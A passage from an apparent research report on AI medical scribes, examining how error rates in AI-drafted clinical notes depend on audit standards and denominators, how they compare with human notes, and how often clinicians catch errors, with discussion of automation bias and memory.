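The same researchers also tested how much their result depended on the review's setup. They took 115 of the 565 notes and had Claude Opus 5 rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors that the first stage had found in them, this time under a more lenient instruction.

The original instruction was for the model to reject a candidate error if there was any defensible reason to do so, or when in doubt. Acceptable reasons included paraphrase, normal habits of medical writing, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. The lenient instruction was to uphold a candidate error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

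| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Every row used the same notes, transcripts and list of candidates. With the same model, changing the instruction alone raised the share of candidates upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Given the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

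The lenient review accepted all 134 errors that the strict panel had accepted in this sample, and 889 more. So both standards count the errors that are hardest to defend, and differ only in how many others they count.

The two figures are useful for different purposes, and neither is the true error rate. A hospital can use the strict figure to estimate how many drafts contain an error that a colleague could not reasonably defend. The lenient figure is closer to the number of drafts that a careful reader would want to change in some way, though it comes from a single model reviewing candidates it had proposed itself.

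Vendors' own research also shows that the error rate depends on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite Vachhani and colleagues (2026), who reduced the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the conversation. For example, if a patient takes metformin and the note adds "type 2 diabetes", one auditor may call this a hallucination and another a sensible inference.

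Human reviewers do not apply a uniform standard either. Fox and colleagues describe a test in which Bergman and colleagues (2026) asked ten clinicians whether flagged errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a second study by the same company's researchers, clinicians working without software found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, the software may have raised false alarms, or both.

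The standard also affects which kind of error seems most common. Omissions were 54% to 83% of the errors in the test by Biro and colleagues but only 23% of the findings in the census. One of the census's twelve passes was only for omissions, and it produced more candidates than any of the other ten specialised passes. But the strict panel upheld only 6.1% of those candidates, compared with 24.6% for fabricated content and 32.2% for wrong doses and measurements.

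A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to use judgement to decide whether a note should have mentioned a patient's holiday or a mild side effect. A reviewer told to reject any doubtful finding of error will usually not count such an omission. If omissions had survived review at the same rate as fabrications, they would have been the largest class of error in the census as well.

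To see why the panel had rejected so many candidate omissions, the researchers had a model examine 40 of them. It classed 26 as unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, and another 10 as recorded elsewhere in the note.

Suppose a patient's penicillin allergy appears in the account of a childhood illness, but the entry for allergies is blank. The census panel would probably say that the allergy is in the note, but an auditor who treats misplaced facts as missing would count an omission. The lenient reviewer upheld 88.5% of the candidate errors for text under the wrong heading, while the strict panel upheld 4.3%.

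Judgements of severity are just as hard to compare. The census graded 77% of its findings as critical, meaning the error could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. The Davis physicians found a potentially serious error in only 5.3% of notes. But the census had discarded most minor errors before grading, while the physicians were asked to report every error they noticed. The two figures also can't be compared directly because the first is a percentage of findings and the second is a percentage of notes.

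### Per sentence, per note or per error

Doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues marked 191 hallucinated sentences and 1,712 omitted ones across 450 notes. These totals can be reported as several error rates, and the choice of denominator makes a large difference.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences as a share of note sentences (191 of 12,999) | 1.47% |
| Omitted sentences as a share of transcript sentences (1,712 of 49,590) | 3.45% |
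| Hallucinated sentences per note (191 ÷ 450) | 0.42 |
| Omitted sentences per note (1,712 ÷ 450) | 3.8 |
| Omissions as a share of all errors (1,712 of 1,903) | 90% |

The average transcript had 110 sentences, so an omission rate of 3.45% means that the average note left out almost four relevant sentences. The percentage makes the notes seem nearly complete because its denominator includes the greetings, repetitions and half-finished remarks that no note needs.

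The totals do not show how many notes contained a hallucination. The share was 42% if every hallucinated sentence was in a different note, but much lower if the hallucinations were concentrated in a few notes. Most readers of a note would care more about this figure than the share of sentences that were hallucinated, because a doctor relies on the whole note and one invented drug can cause harm.

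The share of errors that are omissions can also mislead, because it can rise when the notes get better. If the model had stopped hallucinating but left out as much as before, omissions would have risen from 90% of the errors to 100%.

The 1.47% and the census's 31.3% therefore don't show that a 2023 version of GPT-4 was safer than the scribes of 2026. In the test by Biro and colleagues, 70% of drafts had an error, compared with 31.3% in the census, but that difference doesn't show that scribes have improved, either. Both figures count notes, but the residents and the AI panel applied different standards to different conversations. To measure progress, someone would have to run the same audit on old and new versions of a scribe.

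Two audits report similar figures when both count the share of notes with an omission. The Davis physicians reported omissions in 18% of notes, and the census found them in 15.4%. Fox and colleagues treat this as a sign of consistency and not as confirmation, which seems right. The physicians were asked about anything they would have included themselves, and they may have forgotten some of it. The panel had the full transcript but rejected most of the omissions put to it. Both methods undercount, for different reasons, and could easily produce similar figures by chance.

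### Are human-written notes more accurate?

None of these rates shows that AI notes are worse than the notes they replace. That comparison requires judging human and AI notes by the same standard.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration compared AI-written and human-written notes from five simulated primary care visits. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings. Thirty raters scored the notes on qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

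Two of the recorded visits had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the clinician and patient wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the AI scribes did especially poorly with the noise and the masks. This fits the evidence on speech recognition and suggests that the gap between the AI and human notes would be smaller in a quiet room. But poor sound can't be the whole explanation, because the human notes were better in every case.

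The raters scored quality and did not count errors, so a note could lose points for being badly organised even if every statement in it was true. Such scores can also be unreliable. In an older study of emergency department notes, cited by Fox and colleagues, two ratings of the same note on a closely related scale were almost uncorrelated. Still, random disagreement between raters would be unlikely to favour the human notes in every case.

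Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, found a much smaller difference. They used recordings of 97 real visits from October 2024 to compare notes by Suki, a commercial scribe, with notes that specialist physicians wrote from the same recordings. Reviewers who did not know which notes came from the software reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The physicians' notes had slightly higher average quality (4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.20), but reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's note in 39%. The researchers worked for Suki, so they had an interest in a good result.

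The reviewers found hallucinations in 20% of the notes written by specialist physicians. They only had to say whether a note contained a hallucination, and they may have counted ordinary assumptions, such as a normal finding that nobody mentioned. The physicians had not attended the visits, so they could not remember anything the microphone missed, but they may have filled some gaps with what usually happens. Whatever the reason, the 20% is a useful baseline. The software is not necessarily to blame for every hallucination in the 31% of scribe notes that contained one, and the difference of 11 percentage points is better evidence about the scribe than the 31% is.

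Asgari and colleagues had members of their own clinical team write notes from transcripts. These notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions. Like the group's other experiments, this one covered only 25 consultations, and the company had an incentive to look for areas where its software outperformed people.

Clinicians' notes are also a poor standard for judging AI notes. Two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, pair medical conversations with notes by clinicians, and researchers often score an AI note by comparing it with the clinician's. In their study of LLM judges, Fox and colleagues instead compared the clinicians' notes with the transcripts. All 53 PriMock57 notes and all 45 ACI-Bench notes that they could use had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note, respectively.

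More than half of the discrepancies in the PriMock57 notes were missing facts. Others were plain errors or uncertain statements written as definite ones. For example, one clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a contusion as a firm diagnosis. The researchers graded a third of the discrepancies as critical.

Studies that treat clinicians' notes as the correct answer may overstate or understate how often AI notes are wrong, depending on which facts the clinicians left out. An AI scribe could lose marks for correctly recording a fact the clinician omitted, or get credit for making the same mistake as the clinician.

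The 10.7 discrepancies per human note cannot be fairly compared with the census's average of 1.1 findings per AI note, because the human notes did not go through the panel that rejected nine in ten of the candidate findings from the AI notes. The audit of the human notes also required more detail than many clinicians would consider necessary, and a clinician may leave a fact out of a good note because it does not matter.

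An earlier count also shows how much the result depends on the standard used. Moramarco and colleagues (2022), cited by Asgari and colleagues, found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note from the PriMock consultations. That is about half as many problems as Fox and colleagues found in the notes from the same collection.

There is therefore good evidence only for a narrow claim, that unedited AI drafts score lower than notes clinicians write from the same recordings. The gap was wide in Reddy's study and very small in Palm's, though Palm's reviewers also found more hallucinations in the AI drafts. A high error rate in an audit of AI notes alone doesn't show that they are worse than human notes, because the same auditors might have found many errors in those too.

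These studies also don't compare signed AI notes with everyday human notes, which is the comparison that matters most to a hospital. In ordinary practice, a clinician without a scribe writes notes from memory, sometimes hours later and after seeing other patients. The people who wrote notes in these studies could listen to a recording, which probably made their notes more accurate than everyday ones, and no clinician corrected the AI notes. Whether signed AI notes are more accurate than everyday human notes depends largely on how many of the draft's errors the clinician removes.

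## How many errors do reviewers catch?

The experiment most similar to a clinician checking a scribe's draft used messages to patients instead of notes. Many US health systems use AI to draft replies to questions patients send through an online portal, and a physician edits and sends each reply. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues, who also ran the test of two scribes described earlier, studied how well physicians check these drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained an error.

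*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, an account of the experiment in the trade magazine *Medical Economics*, lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

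Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of four errors in AI-drafted patient messages, so the detection rate for each error was between 25% and 35%. Only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis error. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

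In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians still called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them safe to use and 70% called them accurate. Since 19 of the 20 physicians had left in at least one error, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had "sent" a patient a faulty reply.

Checking a reply should in some ways be easier than checking a note of one's own visit. The physicians had the patient's message in front of them, while a clinician who signs a note often has to remember what the patient said. They could see the misspelled drug name in the draft, and for the other three errors they needed only the message and ordinary medical knowledge. A note also usually has many more statements to check.

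But the clinician was at the visit, asked the questions and made the decisions, so a wrong diagnosis might stand out to them more than it would in a reply to a patient they have never met. The physicians in the experiment also knew that no real patient would receive their replies, so they may have read less carefully than they do at work. It isn't clear whether clinicians would catch more or fewer errors in their own notes. Even for messages, four errors are too few to give a precise detection rate.

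Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on scribe notes. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that studies of scribes have measured documentation time and workload, but not whether clinicians catch errors in the drafts. They propose that medical students and residents practise on drafts with planted errors after simulated visits, rating their confidence in each review before seeing how many errors they caught.

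### Reviewers who were looking for errors

Reviewers have caught more errors in studies that specifically asked them to look for errors. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had clinicians compare AI summaries with the conversations or hospital records they came from and highlight important content the summaries had left out. In the 38 reviews done without software help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on average.

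The reviewers spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review, whereas *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. The reviewers missed half of the errors they were looking for, even though they had the source open and may have spent more time than clinicians usually do.

That figure comes from only three clinicians and depends on what counts as an omission. GPT-5, a language model, classified which missing sentences were important, using a human-written summary as a guide. When two clinicians separately marked the omissions in a sample of conversations, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the omissions counted as missed may therefore be facts the reviewers saw and thought unimportant.

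The hospital records also made the task unusually hard. By GPT-5's count, the summaries left out about 56 important sentences per hospital record, compared with about six per conversation. Reviewers of the hospital records therefore had to mark dozens of missing sentences, which is a different task from noticing one missing allergy.

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) tested in *MEDEC* whether doctors can find an error from the text alone. They assembled 3,848 medical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Most came from exam questions, where the planted error was a wrong answer written into the patient's story. The rest were real hospital notes, where medical students planted any error by replacing a correct term with a wrong one.

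Two doctors each judged whether texts contained an error and, if so, which sentence it was in. The 569 texts they reviewed came from a test set in which 51% of texts contained an error, so a doctor who flagged every text would have been correct about half the time.

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All texts: right about whether there was an error | 79.6% | 71.6% |
| All texts: right about the sentence as well | 65.9% | 66.8% |
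| Hospital notes: right about whether there was an error | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| Hospital notes: right about the sentence as well | 41.8% | 71.3% |

These scores include correct texts that the doctors rightly passed. In about a third of the hospital notes, Doctor 1 realised there was an error but picked the wrong sentence. A reviewer who did this would leave the error in the note and might change a correct statement.

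Ben Abacha and colleagues also give results for each type of error, which allow an estimate of overall detection rates. Doctor 1 flagged about 81% of the texts that contained an error and Doctor 2 about 71%, and each identified the faulty sentence in about 66%. Given their scores in the table, they must also have wrongly flagged roughly 22% and 28% of the correct texts. Clinicians who doubted correct notes that often in practice would spend a lot of time checking them.

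Most plausible errors in a scribe's note are probably harder to find than the MEDEC errors. The medical students had to choose errors that contradicted at least two other parts of the note, so a careful doctor could notice the contradictions. Both doctors flagged at least 80% of the texts that recommended a wrong drug. But when a scribe turned ibuprofen into nifedipine, as described earlier, a reader had no such contradiction to notice. MEDEC also contains no omissions.

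In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 radiologists to proofread 100 Chinese reports, half of which had planted errors. The 64 errors included swaps of left and right, misspellings, wrong units and findings missing from the report's conclusion.

The radiologists caught 65% of the errors on average, but individual rates ranged from 36% to 94%. The four senior radiologists averaged 81%, the four attending radiologists (qualified but less senior) 68%, and the four residents 45%. False alarms were rare in every group, with each radiologist raising them in only 2 to 8 of the 100 reports, so the residents did not make up for missing more errors by raising fewer false alarms.

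Detection rates may not be much lower for errors that arise naturally. Shen and colleagues also used reports that had failed quality control at two other hospitals. A resident caught 62% of the errors in those reports, and an attending radiologist caught 72%.

The radiologists found 62% of omissions on average, almost as high a rate as for other errors. But the reports still contained evidence of what had been omitted. In one example, the findings describe fluid in the sinuses and the conclusion calls the scan normal, so a reader can find the error by comparing the two. That would not work if a scribe had left a symptom out of the note altogether, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the argument that omissions are the hardest errors to see.

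In both proofreading tests, about half of the texts contained an error, and the readers knew that finding errors was their only task. In the message experiment, fewer than a quarter of the drafts were faulty, and the physicians also had to produce a reply. Serious errors, at least, are rarer still in real use. The Davis physicians reported them in about 1 in 19 drafts. A clinician signing notes at the end of the day is more like the physicians answering messages, so the proofreading results probably overestimate how many errors that clinician would catch.

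### Why transcriptionists did better

The most encouraging result comes from a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues of notes that doctors dictated to speech-recognition software and professional transcriptionists then corrected. The transcriptionists removed most of the recognition errors. *For the record* reports, apparently from this study, that human review cut the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. If the reviewers introduced no new errors, they removed every clinically significant error from about 88% of the affected notes.

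A transcriptionist's most important advantage over a busy clinician is the recording. They can play it while reading the text and stop wherever the two differ, so they do not need to remember the visit or judge whether a sentence is likely. Correcting the text is also their job, while a clinician has to fit it in between patients or after the last one.

A transcribed dictation is also easier to check than a scribe's draft. Almost every word of the dictation should appear in the note, in the same order, so a transcriptionist can notice a missing sentence as soon as the recording runs ahead of the text. A scribe's draft condenses and rearranges a conversation, so someone checking it against the recording has to search for the basis of each statement and decide whether each missing remark mattered. Transcriptionists can also use slips in the text, which a scribe's language model would smooth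 over, to decide where to listen again.

The clinician's one advantage over a transcriptionist is knowing what should have happened. If a doctor dictated the wrong dose, a transcriptionist would probably type it as dictated.

The 2018 result shows that people can remove most errors from machine-written text when they have the recording, enough time and a text that follows the recording closely. Clinicians who sign scribe notes often have none of these.

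### Why editing is weak evidence of checking

Hospitals rarely know how many errors their clinicians catch, but they can measure how much of each draft the clinicians change. At Davis, the scribe's vendor counted the words that physicians added, replaced or deleted and compared the total with the length of the finished note. According to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Because of technical problems, these figures cover only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes.

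One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed an average of 69.3%. The data do not show that the second physician was more careful than the first.

An unedited note may have been correct. When the Davis physicians assessed drafts for errors, they gave 68% of them the top score. The vendor's figure would be the same whether a physician had read all 143 unedited notes closely and found nothing to change or had signed them unread.

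Heavy editing doesn't show that the draft had many errors, either. The ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis gave the top score to all 26 drafts they assessed. Yet in the 21 of their notes with editing data, they changed a median of 34% of the words, about four times as much as the family doctors did. These may not be the same notes, and the samples are small, but the specialists seem to have been rewriting text they considered accurate.

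The interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, help explain why. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that 26 of them mentioned edits that made a note more professional or quicker to read, 25 mentioned adding the detail their specialty needs, and 25 mentioned billing or legal requirements. Only 17 mentioned correcting inaccuracies. The interviewers had shown them examples of typical edits, which may have prompted some answers, and the counts do not show how often clinicians make each kind of edit.

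The clinicians would need to make many of the edits they described even if the scribe had recorded the visit perfectly. One wanted "black stool" to read "patient denies melena", since melena is the medical term. A neurosurgeon made sure the history stated how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers ask for this before they approve an operation. A rheumatologist writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turns out differently.

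Some edits both protect the clinician and make the note accurate, such as restoring the clinician's "possibly" to a diagnosis that the draft states as certain. But an edit of any kind shows only that the clinician read that part of the note. A clinician who shortens the history may never look at the medication list.

For each of the four faulty drafts in the message experiment, at least 13 of the 20 physicians left the error in, but no more than nine sent the draft unedited. So at least four physicians edited each draft without correcting its error.

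The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much a correction mattered. If the scribe drops the "no" from "no history of chest pain", the physician can fix the note by adding one word. In a 300-word note, that is a 0.3% change, while cutting a wordy but accurate paragraph could count as 20%.

The Davis researchers suggest watching for changes in how many notes physicians leave unedited or edit heavily, as an early sign of declining vigilance. A sudden rise in unedited notes might well be worth investigating, but a hospital can't tell from the editing figures alone whether physicians have become less vigilant or the scribe has improved.

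### How many errors are left after review?

The share of signed notes that still contain a serious error depends on how many drafts have one and how many of those errors the reviewers catch. If a share p of drafts has a serious error and reviewers catch a share d of these errors, the share that remains is:

p × (1 − d)

At Davis, 5.3% of drafts contained a serious error (p). In the message experiment, reviewers caught about one third of errors (d). If reviewers at Davis caught the same share, about 35 in every 1,000 signed notes would still contain a serious error (0.053 × 2/3), or roughly 270 of the 7,545 notes in the Davis pilot.

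This is only an illustration, because one figure comes from notes and the other from replies to patients, with different physicians, software and errors. The table shows how the result changes with detection rates from the other studies.

| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Notes per 1,000 left with a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No review at all | 53 |
| 33% | Physicians editing AI replies to patients | 35 |
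| 50% | Clinicians looking for omissions with the source open | 26 |
| 65% | Radiologists proofreading reports | 19 |
| 88% | Human review of dictated notes | 6 |

The Davis figure includes only errors that the physicians noticed, so every number in the last column is probably too low. If they noticed half of the serious errors, the true p would be 10.6%. With a detection rate of one third in everyday use, about 71 of every 1,000 signed notes would then still contain a serious error.

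The formula also treats each faulty draft as having one serious error. If a draft has two, and the reviewer has a one-in-three chance of catching each, the reviewer will catch both only one time in nine, and the signed note will otherwise still contain at least one of them.

The message experiment showed no sign that reviewers catch serious errors more often than minor ones. Physicians were no more likely to catch the error involving the child with ketoacidosis than a misspelled drug name in a reply to another patient, although the child was in more danger.

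An average also hides large differences between reviewers. If clinicians checking notes varied as much as the radiologists did, the best reader would leave a serious error in about 3 of every 1,000 notes and the weakest in about 34. A hospital could not tell which clinicians' notes to worry about from its average or from the amount of editing.

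## Why do attentive readers miss plausible errors?

Reviewers missed many errors even when finding errors was their only task, so carelessness can't fully explain the low detection rates. Psychologists have studied several other causes. People check less when a machine is usually right, and they become less willing to call something an error when errors are rare. Their memory of the visit fades or changes, and smooth text gives them little reason to stop. Almost all the experiments used other tasks, such as reading mammograms or watching cockpit instruments, so applying the results to a clinician checking a note takes some judgement.

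### Relying on the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. In one of the best-known early experiments, published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid was usually right. When it failed to announce an event, students with the aid were more likely to miss the event than students who had only the instruments. When it gave a wrong instruction, many followed it even though the instruments contradicted it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the psychologists' conclusion that automated cues seem to make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information".

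In this research, "omission" and "commission" describe what the person does. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert, and a commission error is following the machine's wrong advice. In audits of scribes, the same words describe errors in the note, so the two meanings can conflict. For example, a note that records a planned ECG as done contains a commission error, but a doctor who therefore never orders the ECG makes an omission error.

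Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias through attention in a 2010 review. A person with several things to do shifts attention from the task that a reliable machine seems to be handling to the others. Conscientious people and experts do this too. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, notes the irony that hospitals introduce AI tools to reduce mental effort, so clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that benefit.

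Some of the largest effects of wrong suggestions in medicine come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. With each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

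Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group that received correct suggestions, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only three of the six cases had errors, so the drop in score on those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, so the others had less opportunity to be misled.

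The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm done by wrong advice with the help that the other physicians got from right advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below it. At least some of the difference in such experiments is therefore harm from wrong advice.

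In all these experiments, participants could see evidence that the machine was wrong. The students could read the instruments, and the radiologists could look at the mammogram. A clinician who signs a note often has only a memory of the visit to check it against, which may make deference more likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to an algorithm more often when its output was harder to verify. But clinicians may defer less when the text is about their own decisions.

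Doctors don't always defer to automated advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinicians lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not fit the case and ignored many of its useful recommendations. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings in which clinicians rejected three quarters of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, though accepting the other quarter is still dangerous. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on "algorithm aversion" found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

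These findings are compatible if people adjust their trust to the mistakes they notice. A Kenyan clinician can see when advice does not suit the patient in the room. A plausible error in a note usually goes unnoticed, so it does not lower a clinician's trust in the scribe.

### Looking for something rare

In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) argues that a scribe that was wrong half the time "would keep you sharp", while one that is right 95% of the time tempts doctors to skim. Bala, an analyst at a medical billing company, offers this as an observation, but psychologists have tested something similar in visual search. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

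*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of searches for rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell a target from other objects did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport security officers showed no clear advantage over novices.

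Signal detection theory explains how a reader can miss more errors without becoming worse at telling faulty notes from correct ones. Suppose each note leaves the reader with a level of suspicion that can be written as a number. Suspicion averages 0 for correct notes and is higher on average for notes with an error. It has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so some correct notes look more suspicious than some faulty ones. The distance between the two averages is the reader's sensitivity, written d′. The reader reports an error whenever the suspicion exceeds a threshold.

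Take a reader with a sensitivity of 1.5 who considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad. If a share p of the notes contains an error, the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes is:

threshold = 1.5/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 1.5

When half the notes contain an error, (1 − p)/p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the best threshold is 0.75. Faulty notes have an average suspicion score of 1.5, and 77% of them score above the threshold. When 18% of notes contain an error, as with omissions in the drafts the Davis physicians assessed, the best threshold rises to 1.76, and only 40% of faulty notes score above it. The last row of the table uses 5.3%, the share of Davis drafts with a potentially serious error.

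| Share of notes with an error | Best threshold | Faulty notes caught | Correct notes wrongly flagged | Faulty notes missed per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 113 |
| 18% | 1.76 | 40% | 4% | 109 |
| 5.3% | 2.67 | 12% | 0.4% | 47 |

The reader is equally good at telling faulty notes from correct ones in all three rows. With errors in 18% of notes, a reader who kept the old threshold of 0.75 would catch 139 of the 180 faulty notes in every 1,000, compared with 71 at the higher threshold, but would also flag 186 correct notes instead of 32. That makes 227 mistakes in total instead of 141, so a reader who minds missed errors and false alarms equally does better with the higher threshold, even though it lets more errors through.

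The last column suggests that a better scribe may not solve a hospital's problem. If the share of faulty drafts fell from 50% to 18%, this reader would still sign almost as many faulty notes. The number would fall substantially only if errors became much rarer than that.

Most clinicians would consider a missed drug error worse than an unnecessary check. If a reader considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 5.3% of notes contain errors, the best strategy catches 64% of the faulty notes and wrongly flags 13% of the correct ones. In every 1,000 notes, that reader would query about 120 correct ones to find 34 faulty ones, which is a lot of checking for someone who uses a scribe to save time.

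A sensitivity of 1.5 is realistic for doctors who read a text closely. The two doctors in the MEDEC test had sensitivities between 1.1 and 1.7, based on the detection and false-alarm rates estimated earlier. But those texts contained contradictions, and plausible errors often don't create any. A reader who has forgotten the visit has a sensitivity close to zero for an error like the false nifedipine entry. Lowering the threshold would make that reader query more entries, but true ones about as often as false ones. To do better, the reader needs more information.

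Laboratory studies may exaggerate how far the threshold moves in practice. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every answer whether they were right, because most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Clinicians rarely get feedback on the notes they sign. In experiments on spotting road hazards and recognising cancerous blood cells, people's thresholds did not shift significantly without feedback. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

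A rival explanation is that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after tracking the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. If this also happens with notes, a clinician may read the faulty sentence without taking it in, and caring more about missed errors might not help much.

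### What the clinician remembers

A clinician who remembers the visit can check the note against that memory, and is often the only person who can check it without replaying the audio. Without that memory, someone reading only the note has no chance of catching an error like the nifedipine entry.

Using a scribe may weaken the memory that physicians need to check its drafts. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, published in November 2026, is based on observations of and interviews with 17 physicians. They relied on recall to correct their drafts, but five said that they remembered less since they had started using a scribe. One had been able to reconstruct a previous visit within 15 seconds from a note they had written, but not from the scribe's notes. Another described finding a statement in a draft and not knowing whether they had failed to hear the patient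 say it or the scribe had made it up, and guessed that the odds were "50/50".

Clinicians elsewhere differed on whether scribe notes helped them remember a visit. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, a few users said the scribe's summaries did not bring the consultation back to mind as their own notes did. But clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* used scribe notes to recall details they would not have written down. A detailed note can help someone remember a visit, but a reader who uses the note to refresh their memory can't then use that memory as an independent check on the note. All these reports describe how clinicians felt about their memory, and none of the researchers compared clinicians' memories with a recording.

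Physicians can be expected to lose something when a scribe writes their notes, because people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it (the generation effect). Raka and colleagues and AHRQ both apply this effect to scribes. A physician interviewed at Davis said that writing a note sometimes made them think of a diagnosis that had not occurred to them in the room with the patient.

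Some evidence on clinicians' recall comes from psychotherapy. In *Therapist memory for treatment contents*, therapists had ten minutes to write down every treatment point they could remember. *Maximizing benefits from evidence-based psychological treatments* reports that therapists remembered more when they had used memory techniques that required them to recall and repeat points themselves than when the techniques left this work to the patient. The researchers had not expected this result, and repeating a point aloud is not the same as writing a note, so the finding supports the argument about scribes only indirectly.

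A false draft can also change what the reader remembers. In an experiment reported in *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception*, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-written police report. For some of them the report contained false details, which significantly impaired their memory of the incident. The researchers tried two safeguards, asking people to look for errors and showing them police body-camera footage. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) describes the protection as partial.

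*Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) describes two earlier experiments that combined body-camera footage with a misleading report by the officer. According to Discover, the false report misled people even when the footage did not support it, so seeing what happened did not fully protect them from a wrong written account.

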